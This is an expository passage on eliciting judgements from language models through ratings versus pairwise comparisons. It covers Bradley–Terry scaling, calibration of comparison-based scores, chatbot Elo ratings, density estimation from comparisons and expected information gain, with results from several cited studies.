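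Shah and colleagues also estimated scores from real answers, repeatedly drawing five workers from each format. Comparisons gave about half the squared error of ratings for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and somewhat less for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Ratings had slightly less error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was far smaller than the variation between draws. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks. They also took workers less time.

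### A single model as the judge

The premise about inconsistent scales applies differently to a language model. If a researcher sends every essay to the same model in a separate prompt, there is only one judge, and it can't become stricter from one essay to the next. Its ratings can still be poor if it uses only a few of the available numbers or if its standard for a 7 differs from a human reader's.

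Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, used this second problem to make an early case for comparisons. They found that models and people used the rating scale differently when judging stories and summaries. They tried to correct this by multiplying the model's probability of each score by how often people gave that score, and dividing by how often the model did. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points for stories but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 for summaries. They concluded that the model differed from people in its standards as well as in which scores it tended to give, and proposed that comparisons would bring its judgements closer to theirs.

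The correction experiment does not itself support that proposal, since a model with unusual standards would presumably apply them to comparisons too. But Liu and colleagues also built PairS, which ranks texts by repeatedly merging sorted lists, and reported that it did substantially better than direct scoring. Its simplest form needs at most 573 of the 4,950 possible comparisons to rank 100 texts.

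### Scoring political texts

*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) later gave ratings a stronger test, using three sets of American political texts. Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and two models from Meta's Llama 3 family scored 334 survey answers for fear about immigration, 935 campaign advertisements for negativity, and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings for grandstanding, which means airing opinions rather than seeking information. Human workers had already compared thousands of pairs in each set, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices supplied the reference scores.

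When asked for a rating from 1 to 9, the models mostly used a few numbers. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. A model that used only two numbers would give at most one bit of information per rating, no more than a comparison does.

The models' scores also clustered at different points on the scale. Licht and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. For fear about immigration, alpha was 0.78 between the two larger Qwen models but only 0.08 between the smallest Qwen and the smaller Llama. It ranged from 0.50 to 0.90 for negativity and from 0.23 to 0.67 for grandstanding. The premise that scales are inconsistent therefore holds between models, so a researcher who switches models can't assume that a 7 still means the same thing.

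There is a remedy for some of the bunching that does not involve comparisons. Instead of taking the model's most likely rating, a researcher can average the nine possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,P(k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{9} P(k)}$$

Licht and colleagues compared Bradley–Terry scores from models' comparisons with the same models' ratings, averaged using the probability the model gave each rating. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4 (invented figures), the text scores 7.4 instead of 7. For the comparisons, they asked about each pair four times, using both orders of the texts with both assignments of the labels, and averaged the results.

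The table shows how well the two largest models matched the human reference scores on 100 held-out texts per task, with five worked examples in each prompt. Rank correlation measures whether the texts are in the right order, where 1 is a perfect match. The error is the root mean squared difference on a scale from 0 to 1, so it also reflects the distances between texts.

| Model and task | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, weighted ratings | Error, comparisons | Error, weighted ratings |
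|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B, immigration fear | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, negativity | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, immigration fear | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, negativity | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, grandstanding | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

When Licht and colleagues prompted models to judge texts, rating was usually better for ordering the texts, and comparing was usually better for estimating the distances between them. With five examples in the prompt, weighted ratings had the higher rank correlation in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and comparisons had the smaller error in 12. The paper's conclusion that rating outperforms comparing with prompted models is therefore right about the order of the texts but not about the distances.

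The advantage of comparisons in distances may be partly an artefact, because the reference scores also came from comparisons and a Bradley–Terry fit. Two scales built by the same method tend to have a similar shape, even if another shape would be equally reasonable. The better ordering from ratings is more impressive because the test, if anything, favoured comparisons. A researcher with some human scores could also stretch the ratings to fit them without changing the order. However, this would not separate texts with the same rating, and weighting ratings by their probability hardly helped with Llama 3.3 70B, which put nearly all its probability on one number.

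The study also reports how often each format predicted which text of a pair people had chosen. With five examples in the prompt, the weighted ratings were at least as accurate as the comparisons in 14 of 15 cases. These models gained almost nothing from seeing the two texts together, whereas the workers in a similar test by Shah and colleagues made fewer errors when they compared directly.

The result depends on the weighting. Licht and colleagues found that comparisons gave better measurements than plain ratings, so a researcher who can see only the model's text output has more reason to use comparisons. Even partial token probabilities may be enough for weighting. OpenAI's GPT-4o returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and for more than 90% of texts these left out at least one of the nine ratings. Licht and colleagues report that its weighted ratings of the advertisements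 still reached a rank correlation of 0.92. If a provider returns no probabilities, averaging many ratings sampled at a temperature of 1 estimates the same quantity but costs more.

Whichever method gives better judgements, rating takes fewer and shorter prompts. Rating the 334 survey answers takes 334 prompts. Asking a model to compare all 6,489 pairs in that set, with four versions of each comparison, would take 25,956 prompts, each containing two texts.

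Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because the reference scores contain errors too. Experts' direct ratings had a rank correlation with the human comparison scores of 0.77 for immigration fear and 0.85 for negativity, both lower than the correlations for Qwen 2.5 72B's ratings. Licht and colleagues also took 60 pairs of survey answers on which that model's ratings and the human scores strongly disagreed, and had four people judge them without knowing which source had favoured which text. The new judges agreed with the model on the large majority of these pairs.

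Comparisons were most useful as training data. Licht and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, to give each text a score that predicted people's choices through the Bradley–Terry formula. With 2,000 human comparisons per task, its rank correlations were 0.89, 0.89 and 0.73, compared with 0.87, 0.92 and 0.66 for the best prompted ratings. The same model needed more data when trained directly on numerical scores derived from the comparisons. The trained model rates one text at a time, so the researcher needs comparisons only once.

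### Distracting features

Comparisons can also introduce errors that ratings mostly avoid. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge's verdict changes when an answer changes only in style. Four Llama and Qwen models judged answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six chatbots. After a judge preferred one answer to another, OpenAI's o3-mini rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave the factual content unchanged, including any mistakes. The judge then evaluated the pair again.

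The rewritten answer overtook its rival in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 7. The gap held across all judges and styles, with rates of 25.5% to 42.5% for comparisons and 7% to 12% for ratings.

The rate of reversals depends on how close in quality the original answers were, because a slight bonus for tone is enough to reverse the choice between two almost equally good answers. These figures therefore do not measure how strongly the judges favour an assertive tone. The experiment also had no neutral rewrite as a control, so some of the reversals might have happened after any rewording. And because MT-Bench questions are open-ended, a clearer or more confident answer might sometimes be better.

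A second experiment avoids this last problem by using a criterion that software can check. Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts with three formatting instructions each, such as a set number of paragraphs, and told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed them. When both answers followed all three, a tie was the correct verdict. The prompt allowed ties, but the judges declared one in only 2.4% to 7.3% of comparisons. When they rated the answers separately, the two ratings were identical in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases.

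Identical ratings could mean that the judges weren't very sensitive to differences between answers. To check, Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all three instructions with one that broke one, two or all three. When the tone was unchanged, the judges usually identified the compliant answer in both formats, especially when the other answer broke several instructions. When the faulty answer was also assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, particularly if it broke only one or two instructions, while ratings stayed about as accurate as before. For this criterion, the ratings were therefore sensitive to real faults but little affected by tone.

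The likely reason is that a comparison draws attention to the differences between two answers. If both meet the criterion equally well, they may differ only in tone. This could also affect chatbot rankings. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked chatbots more assertive, those chatbots rose considerably in Elo ratings based on comparisons but less in a ranking based on separate scores.

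Tripathi and colleagues also tested whether changing a third answer can reverse a model's preference between two others. They had two Llama 3 models rank three answers, A, B and C, and then replaced C with a different answer, D. When the changed answer came last, the order of A and B reversed in 10.5% of cases for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model. When it came first, the order reversed in 17.0% and 13.5% of cases. Because the test replaced a third answer rather than adding one to a pair, it doesn't show how often adding an answer would reverse a pairwise choice. It does suggest that asking a model to rank several items at once, to reduce the number of comparisons, is risky. A rating of a single answer can't depend on the alternatives, because the model never sees them.

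### Matching the format to the judgement

Licht et al. and Tripathi et al. mainly used open-weight models released in 2024, and much stronger models are now available. Newer models may bunch their ratings less or be harder to distract. Many also reason at length before answering, which could weaken the case for weighted ratings. Licht et al. left out such reasoning because earlier work had found that it can put nearly all the probability on one answer.

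With that caution, separate ratings are better supported when a criterion is explicit and an answer can meet or fail it independently of other answers, as with formatting instructions. Weighted ratings are also a good choice for ordering many texts along a dimension that the prompt describes in detail. For quantities with a natural unit, such as the length of a river, it may be better to ask for the figure itself, because Lehmann and colleagues found a mismatch between models' choices and the models' own estimates.

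The case for comparisons is stronger when only the text of a reply is available, when people are the judges, or when the aim is to collect human choices for training another model. Comparisons can also separate items that would all receive the same rating, although the researcher has to check that the order reflects quality and not tone. These experiments did not test judgements of similarity, confidence or preferences between outcomes, so they offer little guidance on those.

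Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial before choosing a format. The researcher collects a few ratings and a few comparisons on items with known values, estimates the noise in each, and uses comparisons only if their noise is low enough. The trial is cheap with a language model, and it tests the same model and prompt that the researcher intends to use.

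## When scores from comparisons are calibrated

A latent score places an item relative to the others in its set. Many users also want a probability, such as the chance that a model's answer to a medical question is correct. Calibration means such probabilities match the observed frequencies. Papers on comparison queries use the word for three different claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

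Calibration can refer to the model's choices themselves. If a model compares the lengths of rivers, its choice rates are calibrated when, among pairs where it picks one of the two rivers 80% of the time, that river is the longer one in about 80% of them. Researchers usually check this by grouping answers with similar probabilities. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between probability and observed frequency across the groups, weighted by their size. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that token probabilities were generally well calibrated on multiple-choice and true–false questions. But choice rates also depend on temperature, while the model's knowledge of the rivers does not, so the rates can be calibrated at one temperature at most.

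The weakest claim about scores derived from many choices is that they rank items as humans would. Researchers usually test this with a rank correlation, which doesn't involve probabilities. A stronger claim is that the scores predict how often something happens, such as an answer being correct or people voting for a chatbot.

### Why a perfect ranking can be uncalibrated

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly, and its scores rank every correct answer above every wrong one. The ranking is perfect, but if the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the middle answer has a score of 0.5 even though it is correct, and the average score is 0.5 even though the accuracy is 0.9. Squaring every score would keep the ranking perfect but widen the gap between average score and accuracy.

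Bradley–Terry scores have this problem because comparisons do not determine the zero of the scale. If the average score is zero, a question with latent score $\theta$ beats an average question from the same set with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is the logistic function. A model that gets 95% of the set right and a model that gets 30% right could produce identical scores.

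Conversely, a model that is right half the time and reports a confidence of 0.5 for every answer has an ECE of zero, but those scores are useless for deciding which answers to trust. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* gives this as its reason for measuring something other than ECE.

### Comparing confidence across questions

The method in that paper, relative confidence estimation, addresses a known weakness of direct ratings. When researchers asked GPT-4 to rate its confidence from 0 to 1, it gave the same score, 0.9, for half of the questions in twelve datasets. The method instead uses the prompt "Which question are you more confident in answering correctly?" It pairs each question and the model's answer with up to 15 others, drawn at random, and converts the choices into scores with Elo, Bradley–Terry or TrueSkill, a rating system for games that also tracks how uncertain each score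 is.

The tests covered 250 questions from each of 14 multiple-choice datasets, in subjects ranging from graduate-level science to law and common sense. One baseline was a direct rating from 0 to 1. The other, self-consistency, sampled 15 answers with ratings and combined them into one answer and one confidence score.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC) for selective classification. Let $A(c)$ be the model's accuracy on the fraction $c$ of questions with the highest confidence. The AUC is the average of $A(c)$ over all $c$. Suppose a model answers four questions and only the one it ranks third in confidence is wrong. The accuracies on the top one, two, three and four questions are 1, 1, 0.67 and 0.75, with an average of 0.85. If it had ranked the wrong answer last, the average would be 0.94. The AUC depends only on how the confidence scores order the questions, so it cannot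 detect poor calibration.

The table gives averages over the 14 datasets, using TrueSkill for the comparisons. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Model | AUC, direct rating | AUC, self-consistency | AUC, comparisons | AUROC, self-consistency | AUROC, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 0.774 | 0.856 |
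| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 0.730 | 0.719 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.818 | 0.700 | 0.713 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.726 | 0.713 |

With the best of the three rating systems for each model, comparisons improved AUC by an average of 3.5 percentage points over direct ratings and 1.7 over self-consistency. Self-consistency was slightly ahead only for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and more than half of the total gain over self-consistency came from Llama. But self-consistency had the higher AUROC for three of the five models. The two measures can disagree because AUC also rises with the number of correct answers, and self-consistency sometimes selects a different answer from the one used in the comparisons.

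The effect of comparisons also depended on the subject. For Llama, using comparisons instead of self-consistency raised the AUC from 0.486 to 0.751 in college chemistry but lowered it from 0.920 to 0.868 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. GPT-4o's AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.819 when it chose the harder question without seeing its own answers. Asking it to explain its choice lowered the AUC slightly, from 0.872 to 0.868.

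These results support using comparisons to decide which answers to check first, but they do not show that the scores are probabilities. The paper reports no ECE, and the last step of its method rescales the scores so that the least confident answer in each set gets 0 and the most confident gets 1, however accurate the model is. Its measurements therefore do not support its later claim that relative confidences are "more calibrated" than absolute ones.

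The paper dates from February 2025, and all five models came out in 2023 or 2024. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) tried four ways of eliciting confidence from Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A paired multiple-choice question gave the best overall results on two benchmarks, ahead of a rating from 0 to 10. These models are small, and the method does not compare confidence across different questions, so the result is weak evidence about whether the gains of relative confidence estimation would persist with current models.

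### Turning scores into probabilities

A researcher can calibrate the scores with some items whose outcomes are known. These anchor items, which have nothing to do with the anchor in an anchored triplet, go into the same comparisons as the target items, so that both receive scores on one scale. The researcher then fits a curve from score to outcome on the anchors and applies it to the targets. A common choice is the logistic curve

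$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(a + b\theta)$$

where $a$ supplies the missing zero point and $b$ the missing unit.

In an invented example, a model correctly answers 55% of the anchor questions with a score of −1, 70% of those with a score of 0 and 82% of those with a score of 1. The fitted probability that it correctly answers a question with score $\theta$ is about $\sigma(0.85 + 0.66\theta)$.

| Score $\theta$ | Observed accuracy (invented) | $\sigma(\theta)$ | $\sigma(0.85 + 0.66\theta)$ |
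|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The questions are in the same order in both columns of probabilities, but the unanchored probabilities are 9 to 28 percentage points too low.

The slope is informative in its own right. Suppose the model is right on two questions with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, independently of each other. If exactly one answer is correct, the odds that it is the first are

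$$\frac{p_1(1 - p_2)}{p_2(1 - p_1)}$$

The logarithm of this is the log-odds of $p_1$ minus the log-odds of $p_2$, which has the form of a Bradley–Terry model. If a model chose the more trustworthy answer at these odds, its latent scores would equal the log-odds of being correct plus an unknown constant, and the fitted slope would be 1. A slope of 0.66 means the choices were too decisive. In the example, scores of 1 and −1 imply that the model chooses the higher-scoring question 88% of the time, but with accuracies of 82% and 55% it should do so only 79% of the time. A low temperature could cause this without any change in the model's knowledge.

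Anchoring needs more known items than the table suggests. With 100 questions at each score, the standard error of the slope is about 0.16, so slopes from roughly 0.34 to 0.98 are compatible with the data. The method also assumes that the curve is the same for anchors and targets. If the anchors are trivia questions and the targets are medical ones, the model may favour a fluent medical answer over a trivia answer that is more likely to be right. A medical answer with a score of 0 might then be correct 45% of the time (again an invented figure), while the curve gives 70%. Because the error is in the link between scores and outcomes, only medical questions with known answers would reveal it, however many comparisons are added.

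Some evaluations instead use fixed opponents as anchors. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) has a judge compare each solution with those of a weak, a medium and a strong model, in both orders, and decide which is more likely to have the correct final answer. The comparisons with each opponent give a value of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Fixed opponents make these values comparable between evaluated models, but a value of 0.75 doesn't mean a 75% chance of being correct. Converting the values to probabilities would also require solutions that have been checked for correctness.

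### Matching the scale of human votes

For chatbot rankings, the known outcomes are human votes. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) tried to predict the Elo ratings of 55 chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two replies to the same prompt. Eight language models each judged about 25,000 pairs of replies. A judge saw both replies together and scored each from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factuality and clarity. Kargi and Salinas derived each comparison from these ratings by averaging the differences between the two replies' scores over the criteria and over both orders of the replies.

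They first turned each difference into a win, a tie or a loss and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, as most leaderboards do. The rankings were good, with rank correlations to the human leaderboard between 0.87 and 0.98, but the ratings were wrong by 45.9 Elo points on average. An error of that size means predicting a 57% win rate for an even match. The judge with the best ranking, Gemma4-26B-A4B, had an average error of 55.9 points, about twice the 27.5 of Qwen3-32B, whose ranking was almost as good.

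With every judge, strong chatbots tended to score too high and weak ones too low. Kargi and Salinas attribute this to converting ratings into wins and losses, which counts a 9-to-8 win as much as an 8-to-2 win. Steadier answers also widen score gaps, and a judge that runs at a temperature of zero and averages many ratings is probably steadier than a crowd of voters, who declared about 40% of the pairs ties.

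To fix this, they keep the Bradley–Terry model but replace each win or loss with a probability, $\sigma(\beta s)$, where $s$ is the difference between the two replies' scores. They fit $\beta$ to human votes, leaving out all votes on the chatbot whose rating they want to predict. For Qwen3-32B, $\beta$ was 0.50, so a lead of one point counts as a 62% chance of winning and a lead of four points as 88%. The ECE of these probabilities was 0.03, compared with 0.14 when $\beta$ was 1. Across the eight judges, the average error in Elo fell from 45.9 to 17.9 points, while no rank correlation changed by more than 0.012. Almost all of the improvement was in calibration, so rankings alone would not have shown it.

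Kargi and Salinas then put an interval around each predicted rating with a technique called split conformal prediction. They took 27 chatbots with known human ratings and divided each one's absolute error by its standard error, which they estimated by resampling its comparisons. For 90% intervals, they used the 26th smallest of these 27 ratios as a multiplier $\hat{q}$. The interval for a new chatbot is

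$$\text{predicted rating} \pm \hat{q} \times \text{standard error}$$

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new chatbot is exchangeable with the other 27, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 28 places in the ordering. The chance that it is no larger than $\hat{q}$ is then at least 26/28, or about 93%. This holds even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In tests on the other 28 chatbots, the intervals contained 92% to 96% of the human ratings. Their median width was between 74 and 143 points depending on the judge, compared with 132 to 261 points without the correction to the scale.

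Exchangeability fails when anchors differ from targets. Kargi and Salinas took the calibration from their main dataset and applied it to newer chatbots and to a French voting site, using the five judges that were not Qwen models. The fitted $\beta$ transferred well, with the average error rising by less than one point in both cases, but nominal 90% intervals contained only 71.2% of the ratings of the newer chatbots and 82.4% of those on the French site. Recalculating $\hat{q}$ with human votes from the new setting raised coverage to 94.0% and 94.6%. Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee holds only on average across chatbots, so the intervals could fail more often for one developer's models than for another's.

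The two Qwen judges show how a smaller error can be misleading. On the French data, their score differences hardly predicted human votes, and the fitted $\beta$ fell to about 0.13. This pulled all the ratings towards the middle. For Qwen3.5-27B, the average error fell from 82.9 to 47.8 points, but the rank correlation also fell, from 0.845 to 0.660.

### Combining judges without human labels

Human votes are expensive, so Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, asked whether several judges can correct each other without them. In their model, BT-σ, all the judges share one latent score $s_i$ for each text, but each judge $k$ has its own noise level $d_k$:

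$$P_k(i \text{ over } j) = \sigma\left(\frac{s_i - s_j}{d_k}\right)$$

The name comes from the paper's symbol for the noise level. A judge with a small $d_k$ separates the texts sharply, and the fit gives it more influence. Because the judges share the scores, the ratios between their noise levels are meaningful, although with only one judge $d_k$ would just change the arbitrary unit of the scale. The method needs choice probabilities from every judge, which Qian and colleagues took from the judges' outputs and averaged over both orders of each pair.

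The experiment used eight open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters as judges. On SummEval, a set of 100 news articles with 16 summaries each, the models compared every pair of summaries for four qualities, such as coherence. Simply averaging the win probabilities gave a mean rank correlation of 0.452 with human scores. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to the averaged probabilities gave 0.494, and BT-σ gave 0.505. The significance tests compared the new methods only with simple averaging, so BT-σ's gain of 0.011 over the ordinary fit is less certain.

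The jury had little advantage over its best member, Gemma 2 9B, which alone reached 0.504 on SummEval. On Topical-Chat, a set of 60 conversations with six possible replies each, Gemma reached 0.637 when Qian and colleagues used only the direction of its choices, while the best version of BT-σ averaged about 0.60. The method's practical benefit may therefore be that it protects against choosing a bad judge when no human labels exist to identify the good one.

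Qian and colleagues describe BT-σ as unsupervised calibration. It puts the judges' probabilities on a common scale, but all the evidence concerns rankings. They also tested a version that uses human labels to set a temperature for each judge that minimizes ECE. Its mean rank correlation on SummEval was 0.502, slightly below BT-σ's, so better-calibrated probabilities need not give a better ranking.

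Without outside labels, the model has to infer judges' reliability from their consistency and their agreement with each other. Across the eight judges, $1/d_k$ had a correlation of 0.72 with agreement with humans on SummEval and 0.90 with freedom from circular preferences. If most judges consistently favoured longer summaries, the shared scores would partly measure length, and a judge that ignored length would look noisy. Detecting this bias would require human labels or other known outcomes.

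### Recovering a belief from choices

So far the items have come from a fixed list. A researcher may instead want a model's belief about a continuous quantity, such as the typical size and age of a house in California. This belief is naturally expressed as a probability density $p(x)$, which is high for plausible houses $x$ and low for implausible ones. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) shows how to estimate such a density from questions about which of two points is more plausible.

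They assume a Bradley–Terry model in which the latent score of a point is $\log p(x)$ and the Gumbel noise has a known scale $s$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $x'$ is then

$$P(x \text{ over } x') = \frac{1}{1 + r(x,x')}, \qquad r(x,x') = \left(\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)^{1/s}$$

If the researcher draws both points uniformly from some region, the winning points are concentrated where $p$ is high, but their density, $p_w(x)$, is flatter than the belief itself. In an invented example with $s = 1$, the region has two equal halves, and the belief is three times as dense in the left half as in the right. A point on the left beats another left point half the time and a right point 75% of the time, so it wins 62.5% of its comparisons. A point on the right wins 37.5%. The winners are therefore only 1.67 times as dense on the left as on the right.

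Raising a density to a power above 1 and rescaling it makes its peaks sharper, an operation known as tempering. In the example, a power of 2.15 would turn the ratio of 1.67 back into 3. With beliefs of more than two levels, one power generally can't restore all the ratios, and the main theorem gives the correction needed at each point. Since $p_w(x)$ is proportional to the integral of $1/(1 + r)$ over all opponents $x'$, differentiating its logarithm gives

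$$\nabla \log p(x) = \tau(x)\, \nabla \log p_w(x), \qquad \tau(x) = s\, \frac{\int \frac{1}{1 + r(x,x')}\,dx'}{\int \frac{r(x,x')}{(1 + r(x,x'))^2}\,dx'}$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the slope in every direction. Statisticians call the slope of a log density its score, which explains the paper's title. The function $\tau(x)$ is the tempering field. By the theorem, the log density of the winners always rises in the same direction as that of the belief, but less steeply, and multiplying the winners' slope by $\tau(x)$ gives the belief's slope. In a smoothed version of the example, $\tau$ is about 2.9 where the belief is dense and 1.7 where it is thin.

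Mikkola and colleagues train a diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, to estimate the slope of the winners' log density. They estimate $r$ with a separate Bradley–Terry fit, use it to calculate $\tau$, and multiply the slope by $\tau$. They then move sample points up this corrected slope in many small steps, adding some random noise at each step, until the points are spread approximately according to the belief.

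The method worked well on simulated experts with known beliefs in two dimensions. For a belief shaped like two crescents, the distance between the estimate and the truth after 2,000 comparisons was 0.44, compared with 1.29 for the previous method. In 16 dimensions the improvement was small, from 5.50 to 5.00. For targets with more than four dimensions, the researchers also centred the sampled points on the true mean of the belief, which would be unknown in a real application. If the points come from too wide a region, most comparisons are between two implausible options and reveal little about the plausible ones.

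They also tried the method on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Haiku, with 220 comparisons of Californian houses described by eight features. The estimated belief resembled real housing data in some respects, including distributions of income and rooms per house. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because nobody knows what the model's belief is. A mismatch with the housing data could come from an error in the belief or in the estimate. They warn that results may be unreliable with fewer than about 100 comparisons per dimension, and this test had fewer than 28.

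The noise scale is a more serious problem. Comparisons leave both the zero and the unit of the comparison scale undefined, and requiring the density to integrate to 1 fixes only the zero. The choices depend only on $\log p(x)/s$, where $s$ is the noise scale, so a belief with a ratio of 3 to 1 and a noise scale of 1 produces exactly the same answers as a belief with a ratio of 9 to 1 and a noise scale of 2. Mikkola and colleagues state that exact recovery requires knowing both the type and the level of the noise, and they set the level in their simulations. For a language model, changing the temperature alone can change the noise level. The comparisons can therefore show which houses the model finds more plausible, but the researcher has to supply the noise level to determine how sharply the model's belief is concentrated on them.

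## How much each question teaches

Two comparison queries can cost the same but differ greatly in how informative they are. If a language model has chosen essay A over essay B in 200 out of 200 trials, another trial will almost certainly give the same answer, while the answer for an untested pair is much less certain. A researcher who cannot pay to test every pair needs a way to estimate how informative each one is likely to be.

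### An uncertain answer can be worthless

The usual measure builds on entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. An answer that is "A" with probability $p$ and "B" otherwise has an entropy of

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is 1 bit when the two answers are equally likely, 0.47 bits when one of them has a probability of 0.9, and zero when the answer is certain. A similar sum over all the possibilities measures the researcher's uncertainty about the latent scores. The expected information gain of a query is the average reduction in that uncertainty that its answer will bring:

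$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(\theta \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[H(\theta \mid D, x, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the latent scores, $D$ for the answers so far, $x$ for the query and $y$ for its answer.

Even when a question's answer is as hard to predict as possible, the researcher can learn nothing from it, which is why this calculation is needed. Suppose thousands of earlier trials have established that the language model picks each item in a pair half the time. The next answer has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum, but the researcher will still believe that the choice rate is 0.5 whichever answer comes. Now suppose that the model picks item A in a second pair at a rate of either 0.9 or 0.1, and the researcher considers the two equally likely. The next answer again has an entropy of 1 bit, but an "A" raises the probability that the rate is 0.9 from 50% to 90%. The remaining uncertainty falls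 from 1 bit to 0.47, a gain of 0.53 bits.

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rewrote the expected information gain in a form that makes this difference easy to see:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(y \mid x, D) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[H(y \mid x, \theta)\right]$$

The first term is the entropy of the answer given what the researcher knows now. The second is the entropy that would remain if the researcher knew the latent scores exactly, which is the respondent's own noise. The known coin flip has a gain of 1 − 1 = 0, and the other pair has 1 − 0.47 = 0.53. Houlsby and colleagues call the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, because the gain is large when several plausible sets of scores each make one answer very likely, but the likely answer differs between sets.

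The new form also takes much less computation. With 4,950 candidate pairs and two possible answers to each, the original formula requires 9,900 hypothetical refits of the scores, while the new one needs only the current fit. An older method, maximum entropy sampling, needs even less because it drops the second term. That does no harm if every question is equally noisy, but the noise in a comparison depends on how close the two items are. Houlsby and colleagues warn that maximum entropy sampling can then keep choosing the noisiest questions.

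For pairwise preferences they give a formula that needs only two numbers per pair. Suppose that the researcher's belief about the gap between two latent scores is roughly normal, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, in units where the Thurstone noise has a standard deviation of 1. Then

$$\text{EIG} \approx h\left(\Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)\right) - \frac{C}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+C^2}}\exp\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2(\sigma^2+C^2)}\right)$$

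where $C = \sqrt{\pi \ln 2/2}$, or about 1.04. The table applies it to four invented pairs.

| Estimated gap $\mu$ | Uncertainty $\sigma$ | Chance that the first item wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.005 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.28 bits |
| 2 | 1 | 92% | 0.12 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 81% | 0.38 bits |

In the most informative of the four questions, the model is clearly more likely to choose one option, but the researcher knows so little about the size of the gap between the options that either answer would shift the estimate a good deal.

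### Fisher information and D-optimal design

Statisticians often use a different measure, Fisher information, which describes how sharply the likelihood is expected to fall as the estimate moves away from the true value. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison has a Fisher information of $p(1-p)$ about the gap between its two items. This is 0.25 for an even match, 0.09 when one item wins 90% of the time and 0.0099 at 99%. After $m$ comparisons of a pair, the standard error of the gap is about $1/\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}$. Reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 comparisons when the items are evenly matched, 278 at a win rate of 90%, and more than 2,500 at 99%.

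By this measure, the known coin flip is the best possible question, which seems to contradict the previous result. The two results differ because Fisher information does not depend on what the researcher already knows. An even match is the most efficient way to reduce uncertainty about a gap, but a researcher who already knows the gap learns nothing more about it from the answer.

D-optimal design takes existing knowledge into account. It adds up the Fisher information from all the comparisons in a matrix

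$$M = \sum_{i<j} m_{ij}\,p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,(e_i - e_j)(e_i - e_j)^\top$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons of $i$ with $j$, and $e_i$ is a list of zeros with a 1 in position $i$. The design that maximizes the determinant of this matrix, once the researcher has fixed the zero of the scale, makes the region of plausible scores as small as possible. One more comparison of $i$ with $j$ multiplies the determinant by $1 + p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})v_{ij}$, where $v_{ij}$ is the current variance of the estimated gap. In bits, the gain is approximately

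$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\,v_{ij}\right)$$

For the known coin flip, $v_{ij}$ is zero, and so is the gain.

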